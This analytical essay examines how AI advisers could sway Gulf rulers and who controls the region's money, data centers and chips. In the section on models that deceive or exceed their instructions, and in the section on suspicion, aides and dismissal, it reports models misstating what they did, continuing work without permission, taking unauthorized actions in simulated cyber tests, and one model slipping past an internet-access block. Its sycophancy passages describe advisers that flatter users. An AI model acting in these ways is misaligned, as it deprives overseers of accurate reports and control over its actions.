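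Senior officials elsewhere already take advice from AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins 2026, for Axios) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. But when the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request, the official reply was that he does not use them in his capacity as minister. Outsiders are unlikely to learn about a Gulf ruler's chatbot use if a democracy with a freedom of information law has no official record of a minister's daily use.

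### Flattery

AI models tend to tell users what they like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A courtier who does this is dangerous because he can push a ruler further toward what he already wanted, but the largest test so far found that AI models have the opposite effect.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one prompted to flatter more. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand,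 82 percent predicted it would move them further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information in agreeable language. On tasks with a right answer, it made people slightly more accurate. The extra flattery removed most of the moderating effect, but it did not make people more extreme than those who had decided alone.

This is good news for ordinary users but only partly for rulers, because participants had leaned one way for just a minute or two and had nothing invested in that choice. Mohammed bin Salman, by contrast, had announced The Line to the world and spent years on its design before his board discussed lowering it, which he refused to do.

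Flattery can also do its harm through the choice of evidence, even when the user reasons well, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose a ruler thinks a project has a 60 percent chance of being sound. He then sees five independent good signs, each twice as likely for a sound project as for an unsound one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is sound become

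$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times 2^5 = 48$$

or about 98 percent. The calculation is right if the signs are a fair sample. If the system chose them because they fit what he already believed, he has learned almost nothing about the project and is now nearly certain of it. In an experiment in the same paper, people who worked with an ordinary GPT model on a task about the rule behind a set of numbers grew more confident over three rounds, by 5.4 points on average.

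The two findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly heard considerations they had missed, while a system that supplies only confirming examples adds nothing new. A ruler may get either kind of answer, depending on his question. If he asks what a 500-meter tower would cost and what could go wrong, even a flattering system will probably give him information his managers left out, but if he asks for reasons to build one, it will supply them.

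### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these studies risked a bonus or a test score, and most spent less than an hour with the AI. None of the studies followed a powerful, guarded person whom an AI advised for months on high-stakes decisions.

Some of the differences should make a ruler harder to persuade. He has staff who can check claims, ministers who may want to contradict the system, and strong reasons to be careful. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had volunteered for the conversation, and nobody else was there to argue the other side.

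A ruler probably becomes easier to sway the longer he uses an AI adviser. After months of correct advice he trusts it more, which makes its next error harder for him to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation of varying quality. After a year of answering a ruler's questions, the system would also have a detailed record of his tastes and worries, but it is unclear how much that would help it persuade him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to a reader's personality worked significantly better and another in which tailoring made little difference.

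### Models that deceive or exceed their instructions

An AI adviser's persuasiveness matters for capture only if its aims differ from the ruler's. Developers have recently reported models that disobey instructions and misstate what they have done, but nobody has reported a model trying to steer a government.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation." Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when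 this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

The UK AI Security Institute found related behavior in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model took unauthorized actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did, sometimes after reasoning that the action was outside its permitted scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation.

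These failures fall far short of a plan to capture a ruler. A model that oversteps to finish a task is still pursuing the task someone gave it. The misreporting is more relevant here, because an official who relies on an agent usually learns what it did from the agent's own account. The UAE wants its Cabinet AI Advisor to monitor how officials carry out decisions, and it wants agents to do much of that work. If an agent reported completing a step it had skipped, the monitoring system might pass the false report on to ministers.

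OpenAI found the problem and held the model back, which supports testing before release. But OpenAI was looking for the problem, in tests where it could compare the model's account with a record of its actions. A ruler's office can seldom check advice this way, because there is no log of what the right recommendation would have been.

### The arithmetic of veto holders

Harari's claim that a dictatorship is the easier target depends on how many people an AI system would have to mislead. A small calculation illustrates how much that number matters. Its probabilities are invented, because no experiment has measured them for rulers.

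Suppose a harmful decision needs the agreement of $k$ people, and an adviser misleads each of them with probability $p$. If they judge independently, the adviser misleads all of them with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.2$, that is 20 percent for a lone ruler and 0.8 percent for three veto holders.

Now let all of them consult the same AI adviser. With probability $q$, the system makes an error or pursues an aim that misleads everyone at once. If it doesn't, each person may still go wrong separately. The chance that all are misled is then

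$$q + (1-q)\,p^k$$

With $q = 0.1$ and three people, this comes to 10.7 percent, more than 13 times the figure for three people with separate sources.

| People who must agree | Separate sources ($p = 0.2$) | One shared AI adviser ($p = 0.2$, $q = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The chance in the last column never falls below $q$, however many people must sign. Going from three veto holders to five lowers it by less than one percentage point. If one of the three uses only his own sources, the chance drops to $(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2) \times 0.2$, or 2.7 percent. A prince who keeps his own analysts is therefore a stronger check than two more princes who rely on the same AI. For the same reason, the UAE's 32 specialized advisers add little protection if they share a model.

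Experiments suggest that shared advice makes people's judgments more alike. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study drew together people who had leaned in opposite directions. This probably improved each person's judgment, but a group that relies on disagreement to find errors would have less of it. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a randomized trial that AI may reduce the differences between officials who decide benefits cases.

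The formula assumes that every person counted can stop the decision. In Riyadh, only Mohammed bin Salman and sometimes his father can do that. In Abu Dhabi, the president's brothers can warn him but probably can't overrule him, so they lower the risk only to the extent that he listens to them.

Having more princes can also increase the risk. Where each of three powerful relatives can do serious damage alone, for instance by committing a large fund, an adviser needs to mislead only one of them. With $p = 0.2$, the chance of misleading at least one is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49 percent. The same family can therefore be safer than a lone ruler when its members decide together, but more exposed when each can act alone.

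An adviser also gets more than one try. If each proposal has a 0.8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 55 percent, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody learns from the failures. But a veto holder who caught one bad recommendation would look harder at the next, so this figure is too high for any adviser whose failures people notice.

### Suspicion, aides and dismissal

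Rulers are suspicious people, and the two who matter most here have spent decades around relatives, officials and foreign salesmen who wanted something from them. There is some evidence that training makes people more careful with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8 percent of following it, compared with 18 percent for the public. The public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets' greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap.

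But the cadets' caution depended partly on how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been thoroughly tested, although the description had no bearing on whether its advice was correct. A ruler hears such descriptions from suppliers and from ministers whom the government grades on adopting AI. He is also used to looking for a person's motive, such as a contract or a rival's promotion. An error in a model has no motive for him to find, so his experience at court may be of little use in spotting it.

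The second objection is that aides stand between a ruler and any AI system. Mohammed bin Salman reads what his court puts in front of him, and an aide who dislikes an AI's recommendation can leave it out. An aide who checks the analysis against other sources acts much like an extra veto holder. But the aide is a busier and less guarded target than the ruler, and if he has a chatbot write the summary, the ruler will see it as the aide's work and have no reason to apply whatever suspicion he has of machines. The same aide also decides whether a minister's complaint about the AI adviser reaches the ruler.

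A ruler with personal control could also drop a bad AI adviser quickly, but he would first have to notice the problem, and a slight bias is hard to detect. For example, an adviser might back 60 percent of proposals for new data centers when it should back half. Even an auditor who knew that half was the right share would need to examine about 200 recommendations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5 percent significance level. A state may not consider that many large data centers in a decade.

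Open rule-breaking is easier to catch than biased advice, which breaks no rule that software could watch for. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

A ruler may also not want to drop an adviser he likes. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had more confidence in the competence and integrity of a flattering model. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought a chatbot with extra flattery was less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. So a moderately agreeable adviser that is usually right may be the hardest to give up.

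Replacing an AI adviser with a newer version would not necessarily help. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model before it on two safety evaluations. OpenAI knew this because it had tested both versions. To make the same comparison, a ruler's office would need its own tests or access to the developer's results.

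## Money, companies and data centers under royal control

An AI adviser that could persuade a ruler would gain influence over whatever he directs. In the AI industry, this includes state funds, the companies they own and the data centers those companies are building. Mohammed bin Salman directs nearly all of these in Saudi Arabia, and Tahnoon bin Zayed directs most of them in the UAE. But both countries have announced far more computing power than they have built, and foreign firms have a say in some of the projects that are furthest along.

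### From the crown prince to Humain

In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the PIF and Humain, the company the PIF launched in May 2025. Humain builds data centers, rents out computing power through Humain Cloud, develops the ALLaM models, and sells AI applications to businesses and government bodies.

Aramco, the state oil company, became Humain's second owner on November 1, 2026. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that Aramco now holds 49 percent and the PIF 51. Aramco is paying about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and contributing its own AI, computing and digital assets.

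A co-owner with 49 percent of a company can check the majority owner by asking to see the accounts, and shareholder agreements often require its consent for large investments. The PIF and Aramco have not published such an agreement, and Aramco is hardly independent of the PIF. The Saudi state directly owns more than 80 percent of Aramco, the PIF owns about 16 percent, and the PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, chairs Aramco's board. Private shareholders held only about 2.5 percent after the state's 2024 share sale, which would give them an indirect stake of about 1.2 percent in Humain. Aramco publishes audited accounts, so a loss at Humain should eventually appear there. But Aramco earned more than $100 billion in 2024 and could write off its whole cash payment without much trouble.

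In November the state's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) also agreed to lend Humain up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), according to Arab News. Up to 1.1 billion riyals will help pay for chips that draw about 25 MW. The other 1.4 billion will go toward substations, transmission lines and grid connections, which Humain is sizing for up to 1 GW of future computing. These are the first loans under a non-binding January framework.

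Infra's chief executive, Esmail Al-Sallom, said commercial viability and economic value guide how the fund uses its capital. His staff may well have examined Humain's plans carefully. But Infra is part of the National Development Fund, whose board the crown prince chairs, and he also runs Humain, so a credit officer who wanted to reject the company would have had to refuse him. Humain's majority owner, minority owner and this lender all answer to the crown prince, so none of them would be well placed to refuse the money if an adviser had persuaded him to expand Humain too quickly.

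Sales to state customers are also weak evidence of market demand. Aramco plans to use Humain's services across its operations, and its purchases will count as revenue whether or not a private company would have paid the same price. Foreign sales and investment are better evidence because foreign customers and investors can go elsewhere.

Humain says it wants more outside investors. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told EnterpriseAM that the company aims to sign up customers first, then use their contracts to attract loans and shareholders. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a Saudi data-center fund and plans a separate fund for chips. If private investors put in money, they will want to check Humain's forecasts themselves. At NEOM, such a check might have exposed the campsite that planners had repriced at $704 a night.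 Outside investment would bring less independent scrutiny if most of the investors turned out to be Saudi state funds.

### Tahnoon's companies

Tahnoon's position in Abu Dhabi is similar, but he shares ownership with more outsiders. G42, the private group he chairs, does not publish how much each shareholder owns. Its subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centers, and another, Core42, sells cloud computing and AI services, including to the Abu Dhabi government.

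Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an AI investment fund that G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded as a separate company in 2024. It invests in data centers and chips and owns stakes in several foreign AI developers. In 2025 MGX and the US investment firm Silver Lake bought minority stakes in Khazna, so Tahnoon now chairs both Khazna's parent company and one of its other investors. If Khazna needed money for a new site, he could consider the request at both G42, the builder, and MGX, the financier.

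G42's board includes people who don't depend on Tahnoon for their careers. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists the directors who attended the meeting he chaired at the end of 2025. Two were foreign executives, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Silver Lake co-head Egon Durban. The others were Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala; Jassem Al Zaabi, who runs L'imad; Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive; and Martin Edelman, an American lawyer who has long advised Abu Dhabi.

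Smith can object to a plan without risking his job at Microsoft, and Microsoft could in principle sell its shares. But Microsoft is only a minority shareholder and wants Emirati business. The board's statement cited a "US$15.2 billion strategic investment" by Microsoft, but that figure covers the company's planned spending in the UAE from 2023 through 2029. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for its stake in G42 in 2024. No public record shows Smith or Durban opposing Tahnoon on the board, although boards rarely publish their arguments.

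The UAE's president can also take companies away from his brother Tahnoon, as he did with ADQ in January 2026. ADQ owned most of the power company Taqa and all of the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (Ewec), which buys electricity from power plants for the grid. When ADQ became part of L'imad, these companies passed to the president's son Khaled. Tahnoon still has the data centers, but he now needs electricity from companies that report to Khaled.

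### Is Stargate UAE running?

G42's largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, planned for a 26-square-kilometer site near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 GW of data centers. Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus, though people often confuse the two, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. G42 is building Stargate UAE with the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners plan to open its first 200 MW in 2026. The other 4 GW of the campus exists only as plans.

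The first 200 MW consists of two buildings. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October that Khazna was on schedule to open them in 2026. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said they would come online "very soon" and that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He did not say which data center the chips were for.

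Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, gave the most detailed account in August. He told Khaleej Times that builders had enclosed both buildings, put equipment on their roofs and begun installing more inside. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Khazna would hand over capacity to its customers before the end of the year. Customers would then have to install and test their chips before putting them into service.

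By late November no public report showed that the 200 MW was live. *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), a page last updated on November 23 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, lists the site as under construction with a current computing capacity of 0 MW. An entry on the page appears to show both buildings starting operation on December 1, 2026, but this is a forecast based on a satellite image from November 2025. Epoch's latest image is a year old, so some chips may already be running. Still, the companies have repeatedly promised an opening in 2026 and would have good reason to announce it if the site were running.

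The war with Iran has complicated plans for the rest of the campus. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited six people familiar with the matter as saying that the authorities were reconsidering the plan. Four of them said the 5 GW would probably be spread across a network of data centers in several places. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground and adding air defenses. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

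Spreading the UAE's AI chips across several sites would make them easier to defend and harder to destroy in one attack, but each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Training a large model would also be somewhat slower, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and this takes longer between sites. Outsiders can't tell how much of this decision Tahnoon, G42's chairman and the national security adviser, made himself.

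Electricity also limits the pace. At full load, Stargate UAE's 1 GW would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times what all the country's data centers used in 2025. The full campus would add about a quarter to national consumption. The National describes a solar and battery project, due in 2027, that should provide 1 GW around the clock, and a 1 GW gas plant that Taqa and Ewec are building for data centers. State companies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together, so they can build faster than their American counterparts, but they could build too much if the leaders overestimate how much AI the world will buy from Abu Dhabi.

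### Humain's targets and its building sites

Humain's targets are nearly as large as Abu Dhabi's. It plans 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Amin told EnterpriseAM that the company was aiming for 1.7 GW as early as 2027.

The contracts with a published size fall well short of the 2027 target. In the largest, the Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) is to build 250 MW of data centers for 8.8 billion riyals, and EnterpriseAM reports that the work has moved to execution. At Oxagon in NEOM, the first phase of a new campus is designed for 360 MW, and builders have started on 100 MW. Together, the two projects have 350 MW under way, about a fifth of the target.

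Contractors also have an order, estimated at $200 million, for the first phase of a data center in Riyadh for Humain and Center3, part of the Saudi telecom company STC. At the MIS contract's price per megawatt, $200 million would pay for about 21 MW. Humain's 1.7 GW in 2027 looks very optimistic unless the company has other large projects well under way or plans to count capacity it has only contracted for.

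Humain's first foreign anchor customer, the Netherlands-based cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon. It should receive the capacity in phases from the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Humain's partner DataVolt, rather than Humain, will own and operate the site, according to EnterpriseAM. The crown prince still has influence over Oxagon as chairman of NEOM, which is developing the land around it.

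The table shows how far each project had come by late November 2026.

| Project | Money | Construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Khazna has bought equipment | Two enclosed buildings, with installation under way in August | No public confirmation |
| Stargate UAE, remaining 800 MW | Press figure of $30 billion for the full 1 GW | No clear sign of more buildings in November 2025 | No |
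| Rest of the 5 GW UAE campus | No published financing | None; plan under revision | No |
| Humain and MIS, 250 MW | Contract for 8.8 billion riyals | In execution | No public confirmation |
| Oxagon, first phase of 360 MW | Preliminary deal with Nebius for 50 MW | 100 MW under way | Due from late 2027 |
| Humain and Nvidia, 84 MW of chips | State loan available for about 25 MW of chips | 14 MW due from late 2026; 70 MW needs final agreements | No public confirmation |
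| Humain's 3 GW target for 2030 | Partly covered by the Aramco deal and state loans | Includes the Saudi projects above | No published total |

### From megawatts to chips and dollars

Companies usually describe AI data centers by their electrical power, which doesn't tell a reader how many chips they hold. Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia gives both numbers. The National reports that it covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Dividing one by the other gives

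$$\frac{84{,}000\ \text{kW}}{27{,}000\ \text{chips}} \approx 3.1\ \text{kW per chip}$$

This is more than a chip draws by itself, because each one needs a share of the servers, networking and other equipment around it. At the same rate, Humain's 3 GW target would mean

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{3.1\ \text{kW per chip}} \approx 970{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

or nearly a million. The Nvidia plan amounts to 2.8 percent of the target.

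The average of 3.1 kW per chip covers two generations of Nvidia chips. The plan starts with 14 MW for about 6,000 B300 chips, or 2.3 kW each. Another 70 MW will power about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, or 3.3 kW each. If Humain filled all 3 GW with the newer chips, it would need about 900,000. If the 3 GW also had to cover cooling and other overheads, and these took a fifth of it, the rest would power about 770,000 chips at the average rate.

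Newer chips also do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most leading developers used in 2023. It projects that the full 1 GW, expected around January 2028, will match about 2 million. The later 800 MW would deliver about 75 percent more computing per megawatt than the first 200. A country that builds late gets more computing from its electricity, although its competitors can buy the same chips.

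The largest operating AI data center in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking was Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. It had about 946 MW of power. Humain's whole plan with Nvidia is about 9 percent of that, and the first two buildings of Stargate UAE would be about a fifth. If Humain reached 3 GW in 2030, it would have a little more than three times the power of Colossus 2, spread over several sites, though the American companies will presumably have grown by then as well.

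Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports UAE minister Omar Al Olama's estimate as if it covered all 5 GW of the campus. Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, and Epoch estimates $37.9 billion. At Epoch's rate, 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, so the minister's figure probably covers only the first phase or leaves out most of the chips.

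Epoch's estimate works out to about $38 million per megawatt. Humain's 250 MW contract with MIS comes to $9.4 million per megawatt because it covers only the building work. If both figures are about right, chips and other equipment make up roughly three quarters of the cost, so a government can finish the buildings and still have most of the money left to spend.

Reaching Humain's 3 GW target would cost about $114 billion at $38 million per megawatt. Aramco's cash and the Infra loans total $3.3 billion, about 3 percent of that. Humain may not have to pay the rest itself, because tenants such as Nebius expect to bring their own Nvidia equipment. The PIF manages roughly $900 billion, but it has put much of that into companies and projects it can't quickly sell. Humain therefore needs outside money to reach its target, and that need limits the crown prince more than any rule about what he may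 order.

### Models built in the Gulf

Both governments also finance their own AI models, which rulers could run without a foreign company's permission. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of the Abu Dhabi research council that Faisal Al Bannai helps to run, develops the Falcon models. In 2023 an early version, Falcon 40B, led a widely used ranking of openly released models. Later that year the institute released Falcon 180B, named for its 180 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models that are cheaper to run.

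Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think with G42 in September 2025. The model reasons through a problem in steps before answering, and the university said it matched much larger models on mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed this, saying that the model's training data overlapped with some of the test problems and that the comparisons with other models were unfair. The first version was built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A second version, from January 2026, uses a base model that the university trained itself.

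In Saudi Arabia, Humain Chat runs on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM. Several earlier versions of ALLaM were built on foreign models, as was the first K2 Think. A ruler who chooses a national model because he distrusts foreign AI needs to check whether it was built on a foreign one.

One way to judge how far these models are from the frontier is the amount of arithmetic in their training. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

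$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of basic arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, so $C$ is about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$. Epoch AI has estimated about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That is roughly 130 times as much, and leading developers have kept building larger data centers since.

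Falcon 180B's training run was small by the standards of 2026 hardware. The institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips of an older generation. On Epoch's figures, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could in principle repeat the run in about ten hours, if the chips reached 40 percent of their theoretical speed. This calculation ignores the difficulty of spreading one model over so many chips. It also compares the amount of computing rather than the quality of the models, and researchers can now get better results from less training. A 34-billion-parameter model from 2025 can beat Falcon 180B on many tasks and still be far behind the best American systems.

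The two governments' choices suggest that they see the gap too. Cabral describes K2 Think and Core42's model Jais as signs that the UAE can compete, but quotes Al Olama as expecting "a few predominant models in the world." Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models, and OpenAI is the site's main intended user. For now, a ruler who wants the strongest AI adviser available has to use one that his own institutes didn't build.

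### What one royal decision can redirect

A royal chairman has the most control over money that his companies haven't yet committed. Mohammed bin Salman can tell Humain to build in Riyadh rather than at Oxagon, replace its chief executive, or have the PIF invest another $10 billion. Tahnoon can do much the same at G42 and MGX unless the president intervenes. An AI adviser with a slight bias toward data centers could most easily influence these decisions, because the plans already call for more data centers and the chairman would only have to approve a larger number.

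Capacity that a company keeps for itself is almost as easy to redirect. Of the 84 MW in Humain's plan with Nvidia, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer. Humain Cloud is to get the other 34 MW, or about 12,000 chips, and will rent them to AI companies, businesses and government bodies. The crown prince could have Humain give a ministry priority on these chips, or use them to train a new version of ALLaM. Humain Cloud would have about three times as many chips as the institute in Abu Dhabi used to train Falcon 180B, and each would be much faster. That is too little computing power to match the leading American developers, but ample for running an AI adviser to a government or analyzing the records SDAIA holds.

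Data center capacity is harder to redirect once it has tenants. If Humain signs a final contract for the 50 MW and then takes the chips for a royal project, it will probably owe compensation, and other foreign customers will have reason to stay away. This would hurt Humain quickly, because it wants to borrow against customers' contracts. OpenAI's share of Stargate UAE is hard to redirect for similar reasons. Both countries also need American export approvals for their next chips, so breaking a promise to an American tenant could jeopardize those approvals as well as the rent.

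Lenders and partners have a similar hold over the power supply. Taweelah C, for example, is a 2.6 GW gas plant that should help to serve Abu Dhabi's data centers from 2029. Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026) reports that the plant's lenders include HSBC, the Singaporean banks DBS and OCBC, Germany's KfW IPEX-Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. Taqa owns 60 percent of the project company. Saudi Arabia's Aljomaih Energy and Water and Singapore's Sembcorp own the remaining 40 percent and will also hold 60 percent of the company that operates the plant.

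Ewec has agreed to buy all the plant's net output, and the banks rely on those payments to be repaid. Abu Dhabi's leaders could still send the electricity to a different data center, because Ewec is a state company and decides where the power goes. But if they canceled the purchase because of an AI forecast that demand would collapse, they would be breaking a contract with companies and banks from several countries. Such loans usually allow lenders to demand early repayment or take control of the project if its owners break the terms.

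These partners protect their own contracts and don't intervene in most other decisions. HSBC will notice if Ewec stops paying for electricity, and Nebius will notice if its chips disappear. Neither has any reason to ask, or would normally learn, what Humain Cloud does for the interior ministry with its own 34 MW.

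## Who else controls the chips, models and sites

Mohammed bin Salman and Tahnoon bin Zayed can order a data center, but they depend on foreign suppliers for its chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the US government decides which buyers in the Gulf may have them. An American developer often supplies the model that runs on them. If an AI adviser persuaded a ruler to make a decision that nobody at home would refuse to carry out, one of these companies or the US government might still refuse to cooperate.

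### How a chip reaches the Gulf

To buy 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, Humain would order servers containing them from Nvidia or a server manufacturer. US export rules would apply even if the chips never passed through the United States, because the factory uses American technology to make them. The seller would therefore need an export license, which is the US government's permission to ship controlled AI chips to a foreign buyer.

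The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The application names the company that will receive the chips and everyone who will use them. Other departments, including State and Defense, can review it and object. BIS can refuse the application or approve it, with or without conditions, and a decision can take months.

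The National reports that Nvidia announced plans in May 2025 to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Humain did not receive its first U.S. approval until that November. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The department has not published those requirements, but such conditions usually cover physical security, checks on customers who rent the computing power, and regular counts of the chips.

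BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to stop smugglers from sending American goods on to other countries. Such officers can visit a buyer after delivery to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. An inspector can count servers fairly easily, but can't tell from the count what they are computing or for whom.

### The rules in force in late 2026

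The US and the UAE agreed on a much larger supply in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts it at about 500,000 advanced chips a year, roughly a fifth of them for G42. Most of the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the UAE, and the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Neither government has published an agreement containing these figures. If they are right, the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025 were about a third of its yearly share. Those chips would need about 80 MW at 2.3 kW each, the power per chip in the first phase of Humain's latest Nvidia plan.

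On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for the main buyers in the UAE with a list of approved recipients. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a shipment needs no license if the recipient and all the end users are on the list. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widened access to license exceptions. An Emirati company that is not on the list still needs a license for advanced chips, although some press accounts made the change sound like an end to controls.

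| Buyer | License needed for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No end date; excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No end date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
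| Other companies in the UAE | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Decision due within 30 days of a request |
| Humain | Yes | Approval of November 2025 covers the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

The first row matters most for an AI adviser. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can buy chips for its own use indefinitely without a license, so the US government has the least control over the computers most likely to run a system such as the Cabinet AI Advisor. Export rules on particular uses and users still apply, but none that BIS has described in connection with the UAE covers how a government takes advice.

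G42's approval is shorter because BIS expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies," a phrase the rule does not define. If they haven't done so by April 6, 2027, they must apply again to stay on the list. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have described a plan for American investors to own most of G42. Tahnoon might then have to answer to American shareholders, or he might keep control through the board while holding fewer shares.

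BIS tightened a different part of the system in November 2026 with a rule against remote access. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia chips can still rent them in a third country. Under the new rule, a seller needs a license to ship advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which for one chip is

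$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

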